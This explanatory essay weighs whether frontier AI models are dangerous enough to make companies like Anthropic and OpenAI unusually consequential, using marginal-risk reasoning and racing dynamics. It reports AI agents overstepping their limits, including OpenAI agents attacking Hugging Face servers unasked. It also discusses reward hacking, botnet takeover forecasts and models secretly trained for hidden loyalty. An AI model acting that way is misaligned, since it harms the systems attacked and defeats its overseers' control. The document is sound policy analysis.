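# Whether Current AI Models Are Dangerous Enough to Make Their Developers Unusually Consequential

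## What is in dispute, and what each side must show

Large language models are computer programs, trained on enormous amounts of human writing, that write text and increasingly carry out whole tasks. A few companies build the most capable ones. Several of these companies say their products could help an attacker cripple computer networks or make a biological weapon, and that more capable versions might escape human control. In September 2026 two of their chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, said the industry should advance more slowly than it could.

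Some people conclude that AI developers matter too much to govern themselves. Others see their models as ordinary commercial software, cleverly marketed. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can double as a sales pitch. Much of the confusion comes from treating three separate questions as one: how dangerous the models are, how far the danger depends on who builds them, and how the public should treat the builders.

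### The systems and the companies

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly the parts of an artificial neural network influence one another. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the real fragment, and adjusts the weights to improve later predictions, over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped guide.

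Pre-training produces a model that can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. A second stage, post-training, makes it follow requests more reliably. People rate the model's answers, or software checks them where a right answer exists, as in mathematics and programming. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has greatly improved their performance on hard problems.

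Developers choose a model's training data and how it is scored, then test the resulting behaviour, but they do not write that behaviour line by line. Sometimes a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Misalignment is the broader term for a model pursuing ends, or using means, that its developers did not intend.

The model is also distinct from the product. GPT-5 was a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. Developers put safeguards in both. Post-training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and the product adds filters, monitoring and limits on who may have an account. Someone who obtains the model's weights can run it without the product's safeguards and train it to stop refusing.

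A chatbot becomes an agent when developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer it can operate. Software passes the result of each action back to the model, which then chooses the next one, until the task is finished. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may delete files or send a message before anyone reviews the action.

Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind (which makes Gemini). There are few of them, partly because of cost. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Other developers can follow more cheaply through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have built highly capable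 models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier because it needs an existing model, but it does spread existing frontier capabilities.

Most of the leading companies keep their models' weights secret and let customers use the models over the internet, where the company can refuse a request, watch for abuse or close an account. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot see what users do with it or take it back. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) treats these limits as central to both the benefits and the risks of open release.

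The dispute is older than today's models. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of a model called GPT-2, citing possible misuse. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and more than 350 researchers and executives signed a statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2026 Anthropic kept a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon publicly resigned, and Amodei called for a slowdown.

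### Three claims that come apart

The *danger claim* is that current models make severe harm much more likely, or much larger in scale, than it would be without them. Severe harm in this debate mostly means mass-casualty weapons, attacks on systems that whole populations rely on, and AI that nobody can bring back under control. Because the claim is about what the models add, someone can accept that a terrorist might use a chatbot and still reject the claim if the terrorist would have done as well with a search engine.

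The *developer claim* holds that developers' decisions change that harm more than the decisions of users, rivals or governments do. Its best-known defender is Amodei, himself a developer, who writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". On this account, whether an attacker can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and how well the company tested them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the company trained it, how well anyone can inspect its workings, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. But Amodei's sentence also names the societies that govern AI, and he calls for legislation in the essay, so he stops short of the full developer claim, which ranks developers above governments.

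The *treatment claim* is that developers should therefore face more scrutiny, duties or distrust than ordinary companies. People can accept it without having a low opinion of developers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but still opposes letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer, and cites the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that examiners without such backing will end up outmatched or looking for a job at the company.

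These claims can be true or false in different combinations, and the reasons for special treatment change with them.

| Danger claim | Developer claim | An example | What follows for the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Two companies hold a model that can plan a serious attack, and their safeguards decide who can use it that way. | The argument for special duties can go through. |
| True | False | A dozen rivals offer the same ability, or anyone can download it. | Duties on one company achieve little; public defences and rules for everyone matter more. |
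| False | True | A model adds slightly to online fraud, and its maker's filters decide how much. | Ordinary product and consumer law may be enough. |
| False | False | A model adds nothing to severe harm, but half of all offices cannot work without it. | Danger gives no reason for special treatment, though market power might. |

The second row is the awkward one for companies that present themselves as careful stewards. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) conceded that other researchers could reproduce the company's withheld model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that abilities like those of the company's own withheld model would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. If so, a cautious developer mainly controls a head start. That can still be worth a good deal if defenders use the time, but it doesn't let the developer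 control whether the danger arrives.

The last row shows how a company can become powerful through a harmless product. If millions of people write, search and make decisions using its software, the company has influence over them even if the software never helps a terrorist. A critic can therefore reject every warning of catastrophe and still want these companies closely watched.

### Marginal risk

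The danger claim turns on a subtraction. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possibilities. Marginal risk is then the difference between two expected harms:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model available − expected harm with the tools people would otherwise use

An invented case shows why it matters to subtract the harm expected without the model. Suppose that a known method of attack would kill 10,000 people, and that without language models there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that somebody carries it out. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year. A new model makes the attack slightly easier, raising the chance to 1.01 in 100. Expected deaths are now 101 a year, but the model accounts for only one of them.

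Now suppose a second method is equally deadly, but almost nobody has the skill to use it. Without the model, its probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, or 0.1 expected deaths. With the model, it is 1 in 1,000, or 10 expected deaths. That is about a tenth of the total in the first case, but the model accounts for 9.9 of the 10 deaths. The second threat therefore matters more when deciding what to do about the model, even though the first is larger overall.

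The result depends on the baseline, the tools people would otherwise use. Suppose two companies sell models, and either model alone is enough to raise the probability of the second attack to 1 in 1,000. If one company withdraws its model, nothing changes, so each company's own marginal risk is zero. If both withdraw, expected deaths fall by 9.9 a year. "Our rivals would do it anyway" is therefore a good argument that a single developer matters little, but not that developers as a group do. The same calculation can include timing. If the rival's model is six months away, the first company prevents about five expected deaths by waiting for it, plus any that defenders' work in the meantime prevents.

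Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea of marginal risk for open-weight models and set out what a complete analysis should cover: the threat and the likely attacker, the existing risk and defences, evidence of the risk the model adds, how easily new defences could counter that added risk, and the assumptions behind the analysis. They checked seven studies of misuse against this list and judged six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but that it cannot establish an increased risk by itself.

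They applied their method to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long used other tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because the models let non-experts do what had taken skill and good defences were hard to find. The method is still useful, but the first verdict was about the models of early 2024 and is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

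Experiments rarely measure marginal risk directly. They usually measure uplift, which is how much a model improves someone's ability to do a harmful task. The harm also depends on how many people try, whether they can get the materials, and whether those who can already had the skill. A large uplift among students in a laboratory exercise could mean little additional harm, or a lot if lack of skill was the main thing stopping attackers. Marginal risk can also be negative, if a model helps defenders more than attackers.

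### Current models and the next ones

Many of the starkest warnings are forecasts. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the damage from the Hugging Face intrusion as minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with greater abilities and similar misalignment could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. The essay appeared in September 2026, so the earliest date in that forecast is March 2027. The forecast may prove right, but it is not evidence that models in use in 2026 can do this.

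A fair test of whether current models are dangerous has to include models that companies are still testing internally, as well as those already released, because an agent can do damage from inside a company before it has any customers. At least one of the models involved in the July intrusion was still in internal testing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

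Published assessments lag behind both. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of their time lacked the abilities needed for a true loss of control, but they considered only evidence published before December 2025. Their conclusion is a useful record of that period, but it does not establish what models can do a year later, especially as AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement).

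Forecasts do belong in the argument over the treatment claim. Laws take time to write, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a government that waits for a dangerous model may act too late. But a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. A person could therefore reasonably doubt the danger claim about today's models and still support some duties now, but they would be relying on a prediction and should say how confident they are in it.

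### Small chances of very large harms

Expected harm also explains why some people give so much weight to outcomes they consider unlikely. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that kills a billion people comes to 100,000 expected deaths, a hundred times as many as an accident certain to kill 1,000. On this reasoning, "it probably won't happen" is a weak reply, just as it would be a weak argument against buying fire insurance.

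The comparison depends almost entirely on the probability of disaster, which has to be guessed because there are no past cases from which to calculate it. If the true chance in the example is 1 in 10 million, the expected harm drops to 100 deaths and the certain accident becomes the more serious problem. Most people would call both this probability and the original one "very unlikely", and no experiment can show which is right.

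*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, so the worry is hard to dismiss as a fringe belief or a company invention. But the survey asked about AI in general rather than current models, and experts can share a wrong guess. ABC7 San Francisco found no consensus on how likely such scenarios are or when they might occur.

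### What each side must show

People who want special treatment for developers because of the danger have to establish every step of their case. They need to identify a specific route to severe harm and show that current models make that harm substantially more likely than the best alternative tools do, after allowing for defences. They need to show that developers' choices affect the risk more than anyone else's, even after accounting for rivals and open-weight models. They also need to show that the duties they propose would reduce the harm, and that existing law would not already do so. Karpf notes an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could enforce the law against AI companies much more aggressively. If she is right, part of the remedy needs no new rules.

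Someone who is 80% sure of the danger claim, 80% sure of the developer claim if the danger claim is true, and 80% sure of the treatment claim if both are true should be only about 51% sure of the whole argument. A minor precaution can still be worth taking at 51% or well below it, but a drastic one, such as halting development, needs more support.

Sceptics have the easier task because they need to refute only one step in the argument. They can show that attackers do as well without the models, that rivals would supply the same abilities within weeks, or that special duties for developers would backfire. Such duties could, for example, lead to regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. But sceptics must say which step fails, and those who criticise the companies' motives often don't.

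Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising the importance of their own work. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel calls criticism that feeds on a technology's hype and adds to it "criti-hype". Even if the charge of advertising is entirely fair, a company that profits from a warning can still be right, as sellers of smoke alarms are about fires. Sincerity doesn't prove anything about the models either. Motive matters most when the company's word is the only evidence, because readers then have good reason to discount it, and much less when outsiders have repeated the test or examined the damage.

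Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the warnings are a distraction, since armed forces already use AI systems to kill people. Her objection could hold whether or not the larger dangers are real, because it concerns which harms deserve attention first. It supports more scrutiny of the companies and their customers. President Donald Trump, by contrast, calls the talk of risks to humanity a hoax and sees no need for new rules. Defending his position requires evidence against the claimed dangers and an answer to critics like Shoker, whose case for scrutiny does not depend on the threat of extinction.

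## The case that the systems are dangerous and their makers decide how dangerous

Some of the people who run AI companies and some of their harshest critics rely on the same argument. It has four steps:

1. Frontier models can add to severe harm, either by helping attackers or by acting badly themselves.
2. How much they add depends heavily on how developers train, safeguard and test them, and on whether developers release them.
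3. A few companies make those decisions.
4. Those companies therefore have unusual influence over how much severe harm occurs.

The first step is the danger claim. The next two support the developer claim but don't quite prove it, since governments' decisions might still matter more. The argument doesn't settle the treatment claim. Someone who accepts all four steps may want the most careful companies to lead, governments to take the decisions away from companies, or everyone to stop.

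### From dangerous models to powerful companies

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in January, is the fullest defence of the argument by the head of a developer. In it, Amodei worries most about a future kind of AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs in millions of copies at once. He thought it could arrive in as little as one to two years, or considerably later.

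Amodei argues that mass killing has so far required both a motive and rare skill, and that people with the skill seldom have the motive. A model that supplies the skill would remove that protection. In a footnote, he addresses the objection that many terrorists are fairly well educated, so skill and motive do seem to go together. He answers that only able people succeed at hard attacks, so past attackers reveal little about who would try if attacks became easy. That is a fair reply, but it also means that the number of new attackers is a guess.

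Amodei rejects the older view that advanced AI will inevitably seek power, but he defends a weaker claim about models acting badly by themselves. He argues that training produces behaviour nobody intended, and that some of it will be both persistent and destructive. As models get better at long tasks, they also get better at carrying such behaviour through. The risk is real even if nobody can predict exactly how it would happen. But this argument shows only that disaster is possible, and Amodei wrote in the same essay that he did not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

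By June Amodei was more definite, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were now "clearly here". His main evidence was what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security. He thought biological risks might follow soon and that serious risks from models acting on their own might not be far behind. So the danger he described as present was from cyberattacks, which in January he had called much less likely to kill people than biological attacks.

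The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, connects the danger of the models to the power of their developers. Amodei thinks developers' choices change the odds of disaster, and he believes that people can make the risks very small if they choose well. He rejects the view, which he attributes to some people, that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster whoever throws them.

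How consequential developers are depends heavily on how much they can change the odds. If careful work removes nine-tenths of the risk, almost everything depends on who does the work. If it removes only a twentieth, a careful company is nearly as dangerous as a careless one, and the choice that matters is whether to build the system at all. Nobody has measured this for the advanced systems Amodei has in mind. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people's opinion of the company depends on much the same point. Anthropic looks great to those who think the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, while those who think the problems are much harder than that see a grim outlook whichever company is ahead.

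A further difficulty for Amodei is that one careful company can have a large effect only if it changes how other companies behave. He says that how developers build AI matters enormously "in a world with a sizable number of actors" able to build it, but the more builders there are, the less any one of them controls. In January he had already conceded that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices.

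### The race to the top

Amodei calls his answer the "race to the top". A company that builds carefully and succeeds commercially shows its rivals that they can do both. It publishes its safety techniques, which rivals can adopt, and detailed analyses of the risks, which help the public and lawmakers judge the whole industry. It also attracts researchers who care about safety, so competitors have to improve their practices to recruit them. Amodei stresses that this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe version.

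For example, when a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He reports sometimes seeing a similar effect with customers and the press.

Amodei also admits to "a real tension", because leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

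Suppose, for illustration, that four companies each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If a fifth company joins with a risk of 0.2%, a tenth of the others', and the other four carry on as before, the total rises to about 7.9%. The fifth company's care doesn't make the world safer, because its arrival adds a small risk without reducing the risk from the others.

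If the newcomer's example lowers each rival's risk from 2% to 1.9%, the total risk falls to about 7.6% and the strategy has worked. If the extra competition instead raises each rival's risk to 2.1%, the total rises to about 8.3%. The result depends far more on whether the newcomer makes its rivals more careful or more hurried than on its own safety record.

It is hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic's safety practices lead rivals to adopt similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both adopted safety frameworks that share features with Anthropic's, which is what a race to the top would produce. But Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that large companies under similar regulatory pressure might have written similar documents anyway. He adds that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for their revenue and contracts.

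In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed things Anthropic had done that seemed at odds with its mission, including making deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and dropping an earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business, and that the company had needed more flexibility in its rules. He also listed choices that had put the company at a disadvantage, including its support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, its strong safeguards against biological misuse, and its delay of Mythos.

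Mowshowitz, who reproduces the exchange, accepts that these choices required substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The sacrifices are evidence about how much Anthropic cares, but they are much weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google behaves better because Anthropic exists, which Amodei's strategy requires.

### Slowing down together

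In January Amodei had called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company did not build it, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thought the pace could be moderated slightly at most. The democracies could gain a lead of a few years by denying advanced chips to China, and use part of that lead to build more carefully.

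In September Amodei wrote that companies must slow down, for two reasons. The first was that, since roughly that summer, he believed AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. Left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, so Amodei did not treat the intrusion as one company's failure.

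Amodei's forecast that such a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months combines these two reasons. It depends on the agents' abilities continuing to grow quickly and their misalignment staying about as bad as it was. The forecast fails if developers fix the misalignment or defenders secure enough of the world's computers in the meantime, even if the models improve as quickly as he expects. He presents it as a worry about what a swarm could do and gives no probability.

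He saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 but would do so now. He argues that the 2023 models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so extra time would have taught researchers little about preventing such behaviour. He compares studying it in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

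If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would lose the lead that, on his theory, gives it influence. He therefore wants companies to slow down together, with outside evaluators checking that they keep their promises, democratic governments helping to set limits, and the United States seeking an understanding with China. Sam Altman also supports pacing but thinks companies should start without waiting for legislation.

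Amodei still opposes a halt. In November he gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He did not say what evidence would change the company's mind, at least at that point in the essay. "Possible" is also a low bar, because someone can believe that AI could be built safely and still think nobody is on course to do it.

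### Those who accept the danger and distrust the companies

Jacob Coxon made the break between the two camps public on 8 September 2026, when he announced that he had resigned. He was 27 and had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

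Coxon accused the two companies of different faults. In the thread, which Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes at length, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they had to get there first. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (Slack is an office chat program). He was still hopeful that companies and governments could agree to slow the race, though he thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might eventually be needed.

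Coxon's resignation is good evidence about what people inside Anthropic believe and what pressures they feel, but it is poor evidence of misconduct. He offered no documents, and Fortune (2026) published a commentary complaining that he gave no specific examples of leaders ignoring a warning. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would have to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had been at the company for only four months.

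Many of those insiders agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (getting models to pursue what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. His own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, remarks that this account came from the person responsible for the work, not from a leak or a disgruntled departing employee.

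Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about future systems, not based on a calculation that others could check. It also isn't enough to tell whether a researcher should stay at Anthropic, because that depends on what the risk would be without the company. A researcher who thinks Anthropic lowers the risk from 15% to 10% has a strong reason to stay, while one who thinks it raises the risk from 8% to 10% has a strong reason to leave. His statement about the missing plan is a bigger problem for Amodei, because the case for letting careful companies lead assumes that care will be enough.

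Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) argues that this proves the dispute was never about the facts. That is nearly right, but the two men seem to disagree on one factual question, whether a company under competitive pressure can stay careful for long.

Others had left or given similar warnings before Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found the field, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely. He has put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, founded a non-profit in 2025 to develop safer AI away from commercial pressure. His choice shows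 that people can work on the problem outside a frontier company.

By November some of the distrust was focused on Anthropic. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on having AI build more powerful AI by itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic has the strongest reputation for caution of any developer, but if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, the greatest danger may still come from whoever is closest to building one. Anthropic rejects the charge and says safety is still central to its work.

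Karpf's distrust of Amodei does not depend on believing that extinction is likely. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he questions what Amodei has given up because of that concern. Anthropic was winning the race at the time, yet Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, each of Amodei's proposals would also benefit Anthropic, and the company would revise any that got in its way. He concludes that people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

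A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be a good rule. A company that already tests its models thoroughly will gain from a law that makes everyone do it, just as a restaurant with a clean kitchen gains from health inspections. Amodei has also asked for more than self-regulation. His June essay proposed that governments should be able to block the release of a dangerous model. Neither point answers Karpf's objection, which is about who writes the rules. If the decisions are as important as Amodei says, his good character is a poor substitute for somebody with the authority to overrule him.

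### A company with the power of a state

Most of the argument so far concerns accidents and attackers. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a danger that would remain even if models did exactly what their developers wanted.

Cotra observes that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software companies already use it to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them, and auditors, police forces and armies may come to depend on it too. This is tolerable while several companies have models of similar ability, as they do now, with the leaders only months apart. But if AI begins to do most of the research that improves AI, and that research runs ten times as fast, a three-month lead would contain as much progress as two and a half years did before. The leading company's systems might become so much better that neither governments nor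 rival AI could defend against them, and people might have to, in her words, "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

From there she sees two ways for a company to gain the power of a state. The government might come to depend on AI that the company had secretly trained to obey its chief executive. Or the company might keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

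Amodei shares some of this concern. In his January essay, he ranked the groups most likely to misuse AI to seize power, placing AI companies below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He thought ordinary corporate governance was unlikely to be adequate for AI companies. But he noted that they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and that much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or highly suspicious.

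Cotra acknowledges that her scenario depends on how suddenly progress speeds up. If it accelerates gradually, rivals and governments have time to respond. Data centres are large buildings in known places, so a government that noticed what was happening could seize them or cut off their power. The danger is greatest if a company can turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one before anyone outside understands what has happened.

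Two of her remedies conflict with other parts of the safety case. One is to require companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally, so that no company has a secret advantage. Taken literally, this would have stopped Anthropic from holding back Mythos. She also considers keeping several companies level with one another, but notes that a tighter race leaves each of them less time for safety work. Her other main proposal is to train models to obey the law instead of the company, and to have outsiders verify this. That avoids both problems, provided that someone can reliably detect a hidden loyalty in a model.

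Cotra's argument is a particular problem for the "race to the top," in which Amodei wants a careful company in front because it can get the others to follow its example. It implies that a long lead is dangerous whoever holds it, since a company's good intentions today do not bind the people who will run it later.

### Why build something that might be catastrophic?

The usual justification for building a dangerous system is that somebody will build it anyway, so it would be better if a careful developer did. A doctor who dislikes a risky operation may likewise perform it if the patient will otherwise go to a worse surgeon. This can be a good reason, but only if others are about to build the same thing at nearly the same time, they are less careful, and joining the race doesn't speed it up enough to cancel the benefit.

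Every competitor can say the same about the others, and several have. In 2015 Altman argued to Elon Musk that if advanced AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, and the two helped found OpenAI that year. In 2021 seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. Former employees told Nolan that the seven left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Each new company set out to be the responsible one and became another competitor. American companies say something similar about China.

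A simple table shows how this reasoning can trap people who all want to avoid disaster. The figures are invented and represent one company's estimates of the chance of catastrophe, assuming its rival is less careful.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The company slows down** | 4% | 12% |
| **The company races** | 6% | 10% |

If the rival slows down, the company should slow down too, because that lowers the risk from 6% to 4%. If the rival races, the company should race, because dropping out would leave the lead to somebody worse and raise the risk from 10% to 12%. The rival faces the same choice. Unless each trusts the other to slow down, both race and accept a 10% risk, although both would prefer the 4% risk of slowing down together.

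The two tables cannot both be right, because each company assumes that the other is less careful. Suppose they are equally careful, and that one of them dropping out would lower the risk to 8% by easing the competition. Then slowing down is the better choice whatever the rival does, and neither company needs to wait for an agreement. The companies keep racing because each believes it is the more careful one, and that is the belief outsiders have most reason to doubt. Coxon told Mills that what he saw inside the company sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that it could help people justify pressing ahead.

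The reply could still be true, since one company probably is more careful than the rest. The table also supports Amodei's call to slow down together, because a promise that each side can verify would let both companies reach the 4% outcome. But the promise has to cover everyone who could take the lead, and Amodei doubted in January that anyone could persuade authoritarian governments to stop. Coxon is more hopeful about coordination and more willing to sacrifice for it.

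A company could be the safest of the likely builders and still have no authority to impose the risk on everyone else. The journalist Derek Thompson set out to ask Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, what right a private business has to build something its own executives think may be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Coxon made a similar point in the remark about the company's Slack. Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use AI, and says one benefit of a slower pace is more time for public debate. Under his plan, however, the companies would keep building during that debate.

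## The case that these are ordinary products and the warnings help to sell them

Amodei and Coxon disagree about who should build powerful AI, but both think it could be catastrophic. Other critics, including socialists, media scholars, a linguist and advisers to President Trump, think this shared belief helps the companies. These critics agree on little else, but between them they make five arguments: that the warnings work as advertising, that they distract from present harms, that they help companies write their own rules, that a language model cannot have goals, and that the models are much less capable than their makers suggest.

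In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport shows how the warnings look to someone who thinks of AI as a product. He imagines Ford publishing a slick paper warning that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. That would be absurd, but Newport thinks some AI companies have been doing the same thing, which he calls "doom trolling", for years.

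AI developers can be held responsible for safety even if their models are ordinary products, just as a carmaker that believed its trucks would catch fire would have to recall them. The comparison is weaker for rivals' products, because a recall protects the carmaker's customers whatever other carmakers sell. If one company withdraws a dangerous AI model, an attacker can switch to a rival's equally dangerous one.

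### The warning as an advertisement

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that AI companies need everyone to believe they are selling the most powerful technology in history, because AI is enormously expensive, its business model is still speculative, and the investment pays off only if people adopt it in almost every part of their lives. In his view, nothing makes AI sound more powerful than the claim that it could end the world. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". When his essay appeared in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings. Richard Seymour similarly argues in Jacobin that the warnings also imply that the work deserves unprecedented funding.

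A technology that could cause human extinction isn't necessarily good at handling email. A virus can kill millions of people but can't do office work, and a machine might even be dangerous because it is unreliable, which would make it a bad office assistant. But Serazio is describing how an audience reacts, and people can find a bad inference persuasive.

Serazio's own research complicates the argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In these commercials, where companies control every word, they sell AI as a convenient way to organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or cope with a eulogy. Serazio argues that AI is deeply unpopular, so its sellers have to make it seem a natural part of people's lives. That suggests the warnings do little to win over households. If they help to sell AI at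 all, it is probably to investors, large firms and governments, and they may put off even investors. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), the growing alarm in September sent stocks falling.

Many of these critics use the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel introduced in the 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. Vinsel was mainly writing about outsiders, the academics and journalists who accept an inventor's claims about a new technology but call it a nightmare instead of a miracle. Their criticism sounds hostile but gives the inventor free publicity. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, admitted that the outlet's own technology desk was often fond of the genre, and mentioned that social media and biogenetics attract it too.

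Vinsel thinks critics should choose their subjects differently. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 piece in which he complains about researchers who publicly condemn the harms of technology, then study whatever "emerging" technology is fashionable. Many of those technologies are hardly used yet, so they cannot be causing the harms the researchers worry about.

The term fits less well when Seymour applies it to people inside the companies. An academic who repeats a press release adds no evidence to it. Coxon and Hubinger have worked on the models themselves, so although they may be wrong, they are not simply repeating sales claims.

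In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, Vinsel also argues that early stories about new technologies are almost always wrong, and that overestimating a technology is at the heart of every bubble. This is an equally good reason to distrust a precise date for the end of the world and a confident forecast that AI will turn out to be harmless. One reason he gives for the forecasters' failures is that nobody can foresee all the ways in which people will use new tools to exploit others.

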